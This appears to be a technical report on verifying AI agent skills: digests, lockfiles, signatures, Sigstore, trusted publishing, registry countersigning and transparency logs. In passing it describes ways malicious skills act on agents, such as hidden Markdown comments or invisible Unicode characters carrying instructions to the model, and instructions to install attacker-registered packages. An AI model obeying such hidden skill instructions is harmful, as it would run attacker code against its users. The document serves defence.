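| What the installer records | Can the files change under it? | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Version name, such as 1.0 | Yes, if the source serves different files under that name | Telling people which release is meant |
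| Git tag, such as v1.0 | Yes, because someone with write access can move the tag to another commit | Finding a release in a repository |
| Commit | No, but the installed copy can | Retrieving the exact files from the repository |
| Folder digest | No, if the installer checks it | Recognising the exact files wherever they are |

Git calculates a commit's identifier from the contents of the whole repository, its history and the commit message, so committing a changed file produces a new identifier. Most repositories still use SHA-1 for this, an older hash function for which researchers have made two different files with the same digest. A SHA-256 digest of the skill's folder is therefore a stronger check. It also stays the same in every repository that holds an identical copy, while the commit identifier changes even when the author edits something unrelated to the skill.

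Suppose a lockfile contains only "invoice-reader, version 1.0". The user reinstalls the skill on a new laptop, but the source now has a malicious script under the same name and version number. Both match the lockfile, and the installer has no record of the original bytes, so it cannot detect the change. A dishonest publisher or an intruder at the registry could make the substitution. So could a stranger, if the registry lets new owners register deleted names and the lockfile doesn't record the original owner.

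Package managers for ordinary software detect changes by storing a digest beside each name and version, and some skill installers do the same. Tank, a package manager for skills, stores a SHA-512 digest of each archive, compares the download with it and refuses to unpack a file that does not match. A skill can also come inside an ordinary package. Gooding (2026), in *vlt 1.5.0 Adds Agent Skills Management*, reports that the JavaScript package manager vlt can link skills from a project's packages to coding agents, and that the project's lockfile fixes their versions.

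A digest in a lockfile helps only if the installer uses it to reject changes. Skills CLI keeps two lockfiles. For skills installed across a user's whole account, it gets the hash of the skill's folder in the repository from GitHub and compares it with the one it received earlier. This detects new releases, but it does not check the files on the user's disk, so it would not detect another program editing them. According to Skills CLI's *Update system*, an update downloads the latest files and replaces the stored hash with the new one. The user sees the skill's name and a yes-or-no question.

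The second lockfile belongs to a project, and its digest is computed from the installed files. agentskills-cli's *Lock files*, the documentation for another installer that uses the same format, shows a digest beginning f3bc47f890f4 for the web-design-guidelines skill. It suggests comparing the folder's digest with this value in automated tests, which would reveal a local edit.

A skill's files cannot be retrieved from their digest alone. skiletto, an installer that can import Vercel's lockfiles, pins each imported skill to the newest commit on the repository's default branch because the lockfile does not record the original commit. If the author has changed the skill in the meantime, the user receives the new version. A lockfile should ideally record both a commit for retrieving the files and a digest for checking them. Astro's *lockfile* describes how an installer called rosie records the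 tag or branch along with the commit and marks each skill as pinned or automatically updated.

A digest that the installer calculates from the first download cannot show whether that download was genuine. The publisher could supply the digest instead, but users often fetch it from the same place as the files. For example, the Website Specification, a guide to good website practice, publishes a skill and lists the digest b441f83e4d41… for its SKILL.md in a live index. The index and SKILL.md are on the same website, so an intruder there could replace both and every installer would report a match.

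Such a digest still catches damaged downloads. It can also catch an attack on a separate download server, since Cloudflare's draft lets a publisher keep the index on one site and the files on another. If an intruder controls the publisher's own server, the user needs a digest from before the intrusion or from a source the intruder does not control. A signature over the manifest or a public log of digests can provide one.

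### What a user needs to see

A matching digest is reassuring only if someone has inspected the files it covers. To do that, a reviewer first needs a complete file list, with sizes, modes and link targets. The skills.sh campaign showed that a setup guide can contain a harmful command even when SKILL.md is harmless.

The registry should also show the raw text of each file. Markdown, the format of SKILL.md, can contain comments that don't appear on a formatted web page but are still in the file the agent reads. Unicode, the standard for computer text, includes invisible characters and others that reverse the direction of the text around them. An author can use them to give a model instructions that a human reviewer does not see. GitHub displays a warning about hidden direction characters above Lodato's *Compute "dirhash" of a go module directory* (2022), a script for calculating Go's folder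 digest. Nothing suggests the script is malicious, and such characters have legitimate uses in languages such as Arabic. A registry should print the code number of each hidden character in the text so that readers can judge it.

A user also needs to know which tools the skill will use and which passwords or access keys it will request. The Agent Skills specification has an allowed-tools field, but it only waives approval for the tools it lists, so leaving a tool out does not forbid it. The specification has no standard field for passwords or access keys, and its compatibility field is free text. Li and colleagues point out that a skill never has to state what it needs, which makes it impossible to judge whether a sandbox around it is strict enough.

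Where a registry does require declarations, someone still has to compare them with the files. NVIDIA's *Agent skill trust pipeline* tells reviewers to check whether the description matches what the executable files do, whether the skill declares its use of the network, shell, files and environment variables (settings that often hold access keys), and whether its purpose justifies each of them. For invoice-reader, a reviewer could search extract.py for network calls and environment variable names. Searching SKILL.md would be less reliable, because the author can ask for a password in any wording.

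Finally, the user needs a comparison with the version they last approved, which may be several releases old. If version 1.1 of invoice-reader adds one sentence to SKILL.md and a request for a cloud access key, the user should see both changes without rereading the whole skill. Another skill installer, ski, shows the differences before it changes any files. A comparison of compiled programs or other binary files can show little more than that they changed, which is a good reason for registries to discourage such files in skills.

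Most users will not read every comparison, so a delay may also help. Alfred and Bob wait 14 days before approving a changed skill unless they write down a reason for an exception. This gives outside researchers time to find an attack, although 14 days would have been too short for the altered skills on skills.sh, which stayed up for about three weeks. Exceptions are necessary because a delay also holds back urgent security fixes.

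### Skill cards and bills of materials

A skill card describes a release in one structured document. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* gives a template with a description, an owner, a licence, intended users, required credentials and dependencies, known risks, outputs and a version. The guide asks for specific statements of risk. For example, it suggests replacing "The skill uses APIs" with a statement that names the service, the data the skill sends to it and the data that must stay private.

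If the card is in the folder when the publisher calculates the digest, later changes to it are detectable too. But the digest does not make its statements true. A user can check some fields against the skill, while others are only the publisher's word:

| Field | How far a user can check it |
|---|---|
| Version | Fully, if the card comes with the release and its digest |
| Dependencies | Partly, from installation commands and the packages that scripts load |
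| Required credentials | Partly, from scripts, but SKILL.md can request others in ordinary prose |
| Output | Partly, by running the skill on test data |
| Licence | The text is checkable, but the publisher's right to grant it usually is not |
| Owner | The publisher's word, unless separate evidence links the owner to the release |
| Known risks | The publisher's word, although a user can test specific statements |
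| Intended use and ethical considerations | The publisher's word |

NVIDIA's rule is that a skill card is finished when a reviewer can learn from it, before reading any code, what the skill is for, who owns it, what it produces, what could go wrong and what evidence supports the release. This makes cards quick to use, but a reviewer who reads only the card sees only what the publisher chose to disclose. The template also accepts "Not Specified" as an answer to whether the skill needs a credential, and a user who sees that answer should check the files.

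An agent can write much of the skill card. skills.sh's *skill-card-generator* describes a skill that reads another skill's files, drafts a card and marks places that need human review. Before submission, the generator checks that the markers are gone, but this check does not show whether a person reviewed those passages or only deleted the markers. A card drafted from the files may also repeat a false claim in SKILL.md, since the skill's author also wrote the files used as evidence.

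A software bill of materials is narrower than a skill card. It lists the components of a piece of software, usually with their versions and suppliers and often with digests. For invoice-reader, it would list the PDF library that extract.py uses and every package that library needs. When researchers report a flaw in one of those packages, a company can search its bills of materials for the affected skills instead of opening each folder. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool that produces bills of materials for skills in the common CycloneDX format and writes a lockfile with SHA-256 digests.

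If the publisher writes a bill of materials by hand, it can be wrong in the same ways as a card. Generating it from a lockfile is better because it then lists the versions and digests the installer will use. It can also be generated from the skill's code, but the result will be incomplete. SkillFortify, for example, examines the commands, web addresses, environment variables and code blocks it can extract from a skill, but Bhardwaj says it does not cover commands that a script assembles from fragments while running, or web addresses that the script reads from another file.

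SkillFortify was also meant to detect malicious skills. On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%. F1 combines false alarms and misses, so this score means it missed 20 of the malicious skills. The test set came largely from known attacks, so an attacker who studied the tool would probably evade it more often.

### Packages, web pages and services outside the folder

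The folder digest, D, covers only the files that are in the folder when the installer checks it. Suppose extract.py begins by running "pip install pdf-library", where pip is Python's standard package installer and pdf-library is an invented name. D covers that command but not the package it downloads. Pip might install version 2.1 on Monday and a malicious version 2.2 on Friday, and D would be the same on both days.

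The author can bring most of this back under the digest by pinning dependencies. Writing "pdf-library==2.1.0" fixes the version name but has the weakness of any version name. The author should also write down the digest of the package file, which pip supports in a requirements file:

```
pdf-library==2.1.0 --hash=sha256:<digest of the package file>
```

Pip will then reject a file with any other digest. If one package in the requirements file has a digest, pip requires one for every other package, including those that pdf-library needs. If the requirements file is inside the skill's folder, D covers the digests in it, so a user who checks D also indirectly checks the contents of every package, even though that code was never in the folder.

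This chain has gaps. Some packages arrive as source code and run a build program during installation, and that program can download more files. The author can tell pip to accept only ready-built packages, but a malicious package could still download code when extract.py uses it. A skill may also need programs from a different installer that has no comparable check, or call a program already on the user's machine. SKILL.md might tell the agent to install whatever package seems suitable, which leaves no fixed list to pin.

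Pinning also delays fixes. If researchers find a flaw in version 2.1.0 of the library, every copy of invoice-reader will keep installing that version until the author publishes a new release. The new release has a different D, and users have to review it. This is more work than automatic updating, but the comparison shows them that only one line of the requirements file has changed.

Web pages are harder because people often fetch them to get current information. If invoice-reader reads tax rates from a government website, the author could save a copy of the page in the references folder. The digest would then cover the copy, but its rates would eventually be out of date. The author could instead store the page's expected digest and have extract.py reject anything else, but then the skill would stop working whenever the government changed a rate. For changing data, it is safer to have the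 script accept only numbers in a narrow format and never pass the page's text to the agent as instructions. This limits what a hostile page can do, but the numbers could still be wrong.

A remote service is harder to check. If invoice-reader sends scanned invoices to an online text-recognition service, D covers the service's address in extract.py but not the software on the service's computers or what the operator does with the invoices. The operator, or anyone who later acquires the domain name, can change either at any time. The card can name the service and the data it receives, and the user's runtime can block connections to other addresses, but the user still relies entirely on the operator for what happens inside the service.

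## How can a signature show who published a skill?

A valid signature shows which key signed a skill, but not who holds that key. To identify the publisher, the user's installer also needs a record of whose key it is and which publisher to expect for that skill. Checking the signature takes microseconds, and most of the difficulty is in connecting keys with publishers.

### Signing the manifest of invoice-reader

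The author of invoice-reader generates a key pair, keeps the private key and publishes the public one. For each release, the author builds the manifest, adds the skill's name and version at the top, and signs the result:

```
manifest  = name + version + one line per file (path, mode, digest)
signature = Sign(private key, manifest)
```

The signed text has to include the version number. Otherwise, after the author fixes a flaw in version 1.0, an intruder at the registry could relabel the flawed version as 1.2, and its signature would still be valid.

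Before accepting the skill, the installer checks that:

1. the signature is valid for this manifest and this public key
2. the files in the folder match the manifest, with none added or missing
3. the public key belongs to the publisher expected for invoice-reader

If an attacker edits extract.py and updates the manifest to match, the old signature becomes invalid. If the attacker then signs the new manifest with a different key, the signature is valid and the files match, so only the check on the publisher can fail. An installer that skips that check will accept a skill signed by anyone.

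### Whose key is it?

The simplest arrangement is for the author to generate a signing key and announce the public key, perhaps on a website. According to Sigstore, a free public signing service, this creates two problems. The author has to make the public key easy to find without letting an attacker swap it, and after a theft has to convince users that the replacement key is genuine. An installer can reduce the first problem by storing the key when the user first installs the skill and flagging any later release that has a different one. This method, called trust on first use, doesn't protect a user whose first download came from an impostor.

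A vendor can instead run its own certificate authority, which issues certificates to the teams that release its skills. The installer then needs only the vendor's root certificate, the one all the others trace back to. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* gives commands for checking a signature against such a private root. This approach works well for a company's own skills, but an unaffiliated author can't get a certificate unless the vendor chooses to issue one. A certificate is also only as reliable as the vendor's checks on the people who request it.

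Another option is to rely on something the publisher already controls, such as a web domain or a GitHub repository. This proves control only at the time of the check, and control can later pass to someone else. PyPI describes attackers who buy an expired domain and use it to reset the password of an account registered with an email address at that domain. PyPI now checks for expired domains.

Finally, a registry can vouch for the account that uploaded the skill. How strong this evidence is depends on how the registry checks logins. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study of skill marketplaces, found that the registries ClawHub and SkillsDirectory relied on GitHub logins, while Skills.sh did not authenticate publishers. Skills.sh indexed a skill when somebody downloaded it with the registry's command-line tool, so a listing was no evidence that the owner had submitted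 it.

| Basis of identity | What the user relies on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated key | The first copy of the public key | An impostor supplies the first copy |
| Vendor's root certificate | The vendor's rules for issuing certificates | The vendor certifies the wrong party |
| Domain or repository | Continued control of the name | The name passes to a new owner |
| Registry account | The registry's login and records | Someone takes over the account |

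None of these establishes a person's legal name unless somebody checks identity documents. A GitHub login shows that the same account was used, but several people may share that account.

### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Sigstore spares authors from looking after a key. It issues a certificate for an identity the author already has, such as an email address or an automated workflow, and the author uses the matching private key once. This is called keyless signing, although there is still a key. Suppose the repository for invoice-reader has a GitHub Actions workflow called release.yml, which signs each release. Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describe the following steps:

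1. GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token, a short signed statement that contains the repository, workflow file, branch, commit and triggering event. The token follows OpenID Connect, a common standard for proving a login to another service.
2. Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, creates a key pair in memory.
3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with a small signature to prove that it holds the private key. Fulcio downloads GitHub's public keys, checks the token and the proof, and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the workflow's identity. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
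4. Cosign signs the manifest.
5. Cosign sends the manifest's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which adds a signed timestamp. Cosign then discards the private key.

The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *A Free-to-Use CA For Code Signing*. A user may install the skill months later, so the verifier checks whether the certificate was valid at the time recorded in the log entry. Someone who breaks into the author's laptop a week later can't steal the key because it no longer exists.

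The user, or more likely the installer, then runs a command like this:

```
cosign verify-blob manifest.txt \
  --bundle manifest.sigstore.json \
  --certificate-identity "$EXPECTED_WORKFLOW" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer "$EXPECTED_ISSUER"
```

The bundle contains the signature, certificate and evidence from the log. For a GitHub workflow, the expected identity is a single string containing the account, repository, workflow file, and branch or tag, and the expected issuer is GitHub's token service. The issuer matters because two login services could verify the same email address with very different levels of rigor.

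An attacker can follow the same five steps from another repository and get a genuine certificate, a valid signature and a proper log entry. Only the identity will be wrong, so verification has to fail when the identity is not the expected one. Cosign partly enforces this. An error message that a user posted on GitHub shows that it does not verify a keyless signature without an expected identity. But it also accepts a pattern instead of an exact identity, and a pattern that matched every GitHub repository would let the attacker's copy through.

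Deciding where the expected identity should come from is harder. Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* advises users who are unsure to search the project's README file, documentation or website. That is reasonable for someone who already knows the project, but a user who has landed on an impostor's repository will find the impostor's identity in the README, and the check will pass. A registry could keep its own list of skills and expected identities for installers to check automatically, but users would then rely on the registry to get the list right.

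The installer also needs a trust anchor for Sigstore itself. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions look after the root keys. It also acknowledges that Fulcio might issue a certificate to someone who has taken over an account or a login service. The logs make this detectable only if someone checks them. Fulcio does not monitor the log for users, so invoice-reader's author would have to monitor it for unfamiliar releases.

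### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token, but to authorize uploads to a registry. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes the exchange. A project's owner first tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the project. When the workflow runs, it sends PyPI its token from GitHub. PyPI checks GitHub's signature on the token, compares the token's contents with the owner's settings and, if they match, returns an upload credential that expires after 15 minutes. The owner therefore has no permanent upload password that could be stolen.

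The registry has to compare enough of the token's fields. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, warns in a guide for registries that the generic fields in every such token are not sufficient for many providers. Even matching both the repository and the workflow file can be too weak a check. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that on 1 June 2026 somebody using a maintainer's account pushed temporary branches to two Red Hat repositories. Each branch contained a fake workflow for publishing to npm, the main JavaScript registry. The nine branches that researchers recovered had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

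Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains why a similar method worked elsewhere. Anyone who can push a branch can add a workflow with the right filename to it. The token then contains the correct repository and filename, so npm accepts the release and attaches a provenance record. The token also includes the branch, but npm's default settings do not require a particular one. An owner can prevent this by naming a GitHub deployment environment in the npm settings and restricting that environment to the main branch. npm also lets owners require a maintainer to approve each release with a second login factor before it becomes public.

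Trusted publishing also depends on an ordinary account at the start. According to the npm manual, a package must already exist before its owner can set up a trusted publisher, so the name first belongs to whoever registered it.

In trusted publishing, the proof of who is publishing goes to the registry, and users never see it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that some registries offer trusted publishing without publishing any attestation. Users of those registries have nothing to verify for themselves.

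### Provenance statements in the in-toto and SLSA formats

in-toto is a format for signed statements about software. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework that specifies what a statement about a build should contain. A statement for invoice-reader, simplified from the schema that SLSA publishes, would look like this:

```
subject:        invoice-reader-1.1.tar.gz and its SHA-256 digest
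predicateType:  SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType:             GitHub Actions workflow
    externalParameters:    repository, workflow file, branch or tag
    resolvedDependencies:  the commit
  runDetails:
    builder:               GitHub's hosted machines
```

The subject connects the statement with one exact file. The predicate is the claim about that file, and its type tells the verifier how to read it. SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verification, lists what to compare after checking the signature:

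| Field | Expected for invoice-reader | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Subject digest | The digest of the downloaded archive | The statement is about another file |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | The statement makes some other claim |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted machines | Someone built it on an unapproved machine |
| Source repository | The author's repository | Someone built it from a fork |
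| Build type | GitHub Actions workflow | The verifier would misread the parameters |
| External parameters | release.yml on the main branch | Someone changed what the build does |

The guide recommends rejecting any external parameter that the verifier does not recognise. It also notes that provenance describes a particular file, while expectations apply to everything published under a name. Each release of invoice-reader therefore has its own provenance statement, but the expected repository should stay the same across releases.

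The expected values can come from the first version a user installs, from the author through some authenticated channel, or from the name itself. The Go programming language uses the name, which for a Go package is the location of its repository, so nobody has to maintain a separate list. A registry that identified each skill by its repository address could do the same.

A provenance statement is only as reliable as the system that ran the build. SLSA (2026) explains that npm's provenance ties a package to its source repository and build system, which defeats an impostor package from another repository. But npm's provenance does not require the build platform to isolate one build from the next. An attacker who contaminates a shared cache can therefore get malicious files into an otherwise genuine release, and the provenance will still point to the right repository.

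As in most skills, the files in invoice-reader are plain text, and the build only packs them into an archive. A verifier can therefore fetch the commit named in the statement, compute the folder digest, and compare it with that of the unpacked archive. If the workflow had added a file from elsewhere, as in the second malicious Python package of July 2026, the digests would differ. This comparison works for skills that contain compiled programs only if the author can reproduce the compilation exactly.

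### The publisher's signature and the registry's signature

An author's signature on the manifest is evidence of what the author approved, while a registry's signature on the same files is evidence of what the registry received. Nesbitt says a registry's signature protects against a tampered mirror, which is a copy of the registry on another server. But if a thief uploads a release with a stolen token, the registry signs it as it would a genuine one.

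npm provides both kinds of evidence for releases with provenance. Each has a build statement signed with a Sigstore certificate and a separate publication statement signed with the registry's own key. A user who sees only the word "signed" cannot tell which of the two an installer has checked.

A registry's signature can show more if the registry does more before signing. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds programs on its own machines from source code that vetted packagers upload, so its signature shows that Debian built the program, as Nesbitt explains. Skill registries generally let anyone with an account publish, so a signature from one would normally show only that the registry received the upload.

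Some recent designs for agent networks separate evidence of who published a skill from evidence that it works. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), the publisher signs a skill package locally before submitting it to a registrar. One check covers whether the skill works as declared, another covers its version, digest, signature and registration, and neither result can replace the other.

*InterSAGE* (2026) relies on a signature from the skill's distributor. When an agent installs a skill, its runtime verifies that signature and then signs a statement that the agent holds the skill. The paper claims that checking the distributor's signature and any separate endorsement prevents attacks like ClawHavoc. That seems doubtful if the distributor is an open registry like ClawHub, which would have signed the malicious skills too. An endorsement would have helped only if the endorser had examined the skills and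 found the malware.

### A proposal to combine both signatures with namespaces

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes a system in which the publisher signs a package first, the registry countersigns it, and the user's installer accepts packages in each namespace only from a named registry. A namespace is a prefix, such as @acme, that groups an organisation's packages. The proposal covers AI packages in general, but it would work the same way for skills.

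It is aimed mainly at an attack called dependency confusion. Suppose a company called Acme keeps its own version of invoice-reader, @acme/invoice-reader, on a private registry. An attacker learns the name and publishes a skill under it on a public registry, with a higher version number. An installer that searches both registries may choose the attacker's version because it looks newer. Companies can prevent this by configuring their installers correctly, but a mistake in the settings produces no warning, and the installed files don't show which registry supplied them.

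Under McCann's scheme, the publisher signs a provenance manifest that contains the skill's name, version and digests. The private registry checks this signature, recomputes the digest, and confirms that the publisher may use the @acme namespace. It then signs a statement that contains its own identity, the hash of the publisher's manifest, the time of acceptance and the results of its checks. The package includes both signatures.

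Acme's project settings contain a fingerprint of the private registry's public key, which is a digest of that key, and a rule that @acme packages must come from that registry. In simplified form:

```
namespace:    @acme
registry:     Acme's private registry
fingerprint:  SHA-256 of the registry's public key
priority:     authoritative
```

The installer looks for @acme/invoice-reader only on the private registry. It also rejects any copy whose countersignature comes from a key with a different fingerprint. McCann assesses three layers of defence against five attacks:

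| Attack | Registry restricts who may use the namespace | Installer accepts only the named registry | Installer checks the signatures in the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name on another registry | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Stranger publishes under @acme | Blocks | No effect | Blocks |
| Someone alters the files after signing | No effect | No effect | Detects |
| Intruder changes the registry's database but lacks its key | No effect | No effect | Detects |
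| Look-alike name | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The publisher's signature provides much of the protection against altered files and a compromised database. To benefit from it, the user must already know the right publisher's key, but the proposal's pinning rule covers only the registry's key. An attacker who stole the registry's signing key could invent a publisher and countersign its package, and a user who had pinned only the registry's key would accept it.

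McCann also gives a bound on the chance that dependency confusion succeeds:

P(attack) ≤ P(attacker changes the user's settings) × P(attacker has the registry's private key)

The paper assumes that attackers cannot obtain the key, so the second factor, and therefore the whole product, is zero. This result follows from the assumption and does not measure how secure real registries would be.

A more serious problem with the bound is that the basic design keeps the fingerprint in the same settings file as the namespace rule, and the paper's threat model allows an attacker to alter that file. The attacker could replace Acme's fingerprint with a malicious registry's and would then not need Acme's private key. McCann recommends keeping fingerprints in a separate protected file. This makes the argument much stronger, so implementers should treat the separate file as a requirement.

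The paper is also inconsistent about when the installer checks the registry's signature. According to one passage, it does so on every installation, but according to another, only in "strict" mode. If the second is correct, an installer with strict mode off would lose the protection.

The other evidence is timings from a working implementation on an Apple computer, which show that the scheme takes little computing time. Verifying an Ed25519 signature, the type used in the proposal, took 41 microseconds. Building, signing, countersigning and verifying a small package took a median of 4.51 milliseconds over 50 runs. The extra documents enlarged a tiny 203-byte project to 5.6 kilobytes, which would hardly matter for most skills. McCann reports no trial against real attackers and no test of whether users configure the scheme correctly. The design also has no way to revoke a publisher's stolen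 key, which McCann leaves to future work.

### Look-alike names

If an attacker publishes a skill under the misspelled name invoice-raeder, every signature on it can be valid, because the installer checks for the publisher expected for that name, who is the attacker. SLSA's verification guide and McCann both treat this problem as out of scope, because a person or an agent chose the wrong name before any check began.

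Registries can compare new skill names with existing ones. Bhardwaj lists a detector for this as future work. It would check how many letters differ, whether the swapped letters are neighbours on the keyboard, and whether the names sound alike. It would produce false alarms, since invoice-reader and invoice-header could both be legitimate skills. Showing the publisher's name and history before installation would help in those cases.

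Language models create a related problem by inventing package names. Li and colleagues cite a report of skills with instructions to run nonexistent npm packages, whose names attackers then registered. No legitimate publisher had ever owned those names, so an installer had no correct identity to expect.

### Transferred, renamed and abandoned skills

When the owner of invoice-reader hands the project to somebody else, the new owner's first release will have an unexpected signature. The installer should stop and alert the user, even though nothing is wrong. Ideally, the old owner signs a statement naming the new owner's identity, and the installer checks it before offering the update. If the old owner has lost the key or disappeared, only the registry can vouch for the change.

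A transfer also has to end the old owner's access. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that supports open-source security, describes an audit of PyPI which found that when a project moved between organisations, members of the old organisation's team kept full access and the new owner could not see this. PyPI has since fixed the flaw. A careless owner can still leave similar access in place. PyPI's *security model* explains that trusted publishers belong to projects, not users, so removing a departing maintainer does not remove the workflows that the maintainer authorised.

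Deleted and renamed accounts are more dangerous because a stranger may be able to register the old name. To find skills exposed to this, Holzbauer and colleagues registered abandoned GitHub usernames and tested whether GitHub would let them recreate the repositories, without doing so. They found seven repositories that an attacker could have taken over, and 121 skills in the Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory indexes pointed to them. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers kept the usernames to protect users. They tested only repositories with at least five stars, so more repositories were probably vulnerable.

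GitHub gives every account and repository a permanent number, and checking these numbers separates harmless changes from a takeover:

| Event | Name in the identity | Repository number | Owner number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author renames the account | Changes | Same | Same |
| Author transfers the repository | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Stranger recreates a deleted repository under the old name | Same | Changes | Changes |

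PyPI stores the owner's ID number when someone sets up a trusted publisher, and rejects later uploads if the number differs. npm originally relied on the repository's name, according to Nesbitt. It now binds each new configuration to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release, which must happen within two days.

Sigstore's list of certificate fields includes both numbers for GitHub workflows, but the identity string in the Cosign command above contains only names. A verifier that checks only this string will therefore raise a false alarm when an author renames an account and fail to detect a stranger taking over an abandoned one. An installer for skills should also compare the numbers.

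### Pseudonymous authors

Some authors have good reasons to hide their names, and they can still sign their skills anonymously. An author can generate a key and use it for every release without revealing anything else. Users will then know that version 1.6 came from the same keyholder as the previous six versions, which is often what they care about. They learn very little from the first release under a new key, because an attacker can make a new key for every skill.

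Keyless signing carries more risk for these authors. According to the instructions Sigstore distributes with Cosign, a signature may include personal information such as an email address. Nobody can remove an entry from the public log, so a personal address used to sign even once stays public. Signing from a GitHub workflow puts the account and repository names in the certificate instead, which is safer if the account is pseudonymous.

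Registries can also reveal identities by accident. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's API returned the email address linked to each publisher's GitHub account, though the website did not display it. A registry that privately verifies its publishers has a duty to keep their identifying information secret.

### Copied skills and original authorship

Skills normally spread on GitHub by being copied. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) reconstructed who copied from whom from the history of SKILL.md files across public repositories. The resulting network covers 2,193,119 cases of a repository acquiring a skill. About half of all SKILL.md files are exact copies of another file. One skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copying.

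The apparent source of a copy is often a catalogue that collected other people's skills. Seddik tested the reconstruction on 1,534 folders in which an installer had recorded the actual source. The method dated most copies correctly but identified the recorded source in only 26.7% of cases, mainly because it tended to attribute copies to large catalogues. Only 7 of the 20 repositories that seemed to supply the most copies in an undated snapshot stayed in the top 20 when Seddik credited each repository only with skills it had held first.

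Any of these repositories could sign its copies, and a user who trusts a catalogue's reviewers may find its signature useful. But the signature does not show who wrote the skill, whether the author agreed to the copying, or whether the copy is up to date. Seddik found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source.

A copier can preserve the link by keeping the author's signed manifest alongside a new one. If the catalogue changes only tax-codes.md, the user can verify that SKILL.md and extract.py are still the author's versions and see which file changed. McCann's format has a field for the origin of a fork. The publisher's and registry's signatures both protect this field from later changes, but a dishonest copier can leave it empty.

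A timestamped log entry proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not who wrote it. An author who signs early can show that a rival's claim came later, but if the author never signed, a copier may have the earliest entry. Git history is weaker evidence because whoever creates a commit can set its date. To allow for misleading dates, Seddik never dated a copy earlier than the creation of the repository that held it.

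## How can outsiders tell whether a registry has altered a published version?

A valid signature on a skill does not prove that every user received the same files. Suppose a developer has signed versions 1.0 and 1.1 of invoice-reader, and 1.1 fixes a flaw that lets a malicious invoice run commands. Whoever controls the registry could keep offering 1.0 to one company as the newest version, and the signature check would still pass. If users rely on the registry's own signature, that person could also sign an altered 1.1 and send it only to that company.

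Browsers faced a similar problem with website certificates. Ben Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* describes how attackers used a false certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran in August 2011. The certificate came from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had known of a break-in for more than a month. Later analysis found at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Certificate authorities now enter the certificates they issue in public logs, where domain owners can look for ones they never requested.

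A registry could log skill releases in the same way, and installers could refuse any release without an entry. An attacker who altered version 1.1 for one company would then have to leave a public record of the change.

### A tree of eight releases

If the log were a plain list, a user would have to download all of it to check that nobody had changed it. A Merkle tree reduces the list to one digest and allows short proofs about single entries. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the tree for certificate logs and notes that the method would suit any kind of data.

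Suppose a log has eight entries, each with a skill's name, version and folder digest. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest, the root, remains:

```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
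    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

With "+" for joining bytes end to end, the rules are:

```
h5   = SHA-256(0 + entry 5)
h56  = SHA-256(1 + h5 + h6)
root = SHA-256(1 + h1234 + h5678)
```

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that distinguish entries from branches. Without them, an operator could pass off the joined digests h5 and h6 as an entry, because their hash would be h56, which is already in the tree.

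The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed snapshot is called a checkpoint.

### Proving that release 5 is in the log

Let entry 5 be invoice-reader 1.1. The installer computes the folder digest from the files it downloaded, writes out the entry and hashes it to get h5. The registry supplies three sibling digests, h6, h78 and h1234, and the installer works its way up:

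```
h56   = SHA-256(1 + h5 + h6)
h5678 = SHA-256(1 + h56 + h78)
root  = SHA-256(1 + h1234 + h5678)
```

If the result equals the signed root, entry 5 is in the tree. If someone had altered extract.py, the installer would get a different h5. The registry would then need sibling digests that lead from the wrong h5 to the signed root, which nobody can find in practice.

Each step up the tree doubles the number of entries covered, so a log with n entries needs at most log₂(n) sibling digests, rounded up. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes.

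| Entries in the log | Sibling digests | Size of the digests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 10,000,000 | 24 | 768 bytes |

A log of every release of a million skills could easily reach ten million entries, and the proof for each release would still be smaller than most SKILL.md files.

### Proving that a later tree extends an earlier one

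An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in the tree with a particular root. The operator could delete an entry, build a new tree and sign its root, and still produce valid inclusion proofs for the remaining entries. To detect this, the installer keeps the last checkpoint it saw and asks for a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the new one.

Suppose the installer last saw the log when it had six entries. The root was then the hash of h1234 and h56. The registry now sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the installer computes both roots from them:

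```
old root = SHA-256(1 + h1234 + h56)
new root = SHA-256(1 + h1234 + SHA-256(1 + h56 + h78))
```

If both results match the signed roots, the first six entries are the same in both trees. A change to entry 3 would change h1234, and no single value of h1234 could then produce both roots. An installer that last saw four entries needs an even shorter proof, containing only h5678, because it already has h1234, which was the root at the time. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit for these proofs of one digest more than for an inclusion proof, or 21 digests for a million entries.

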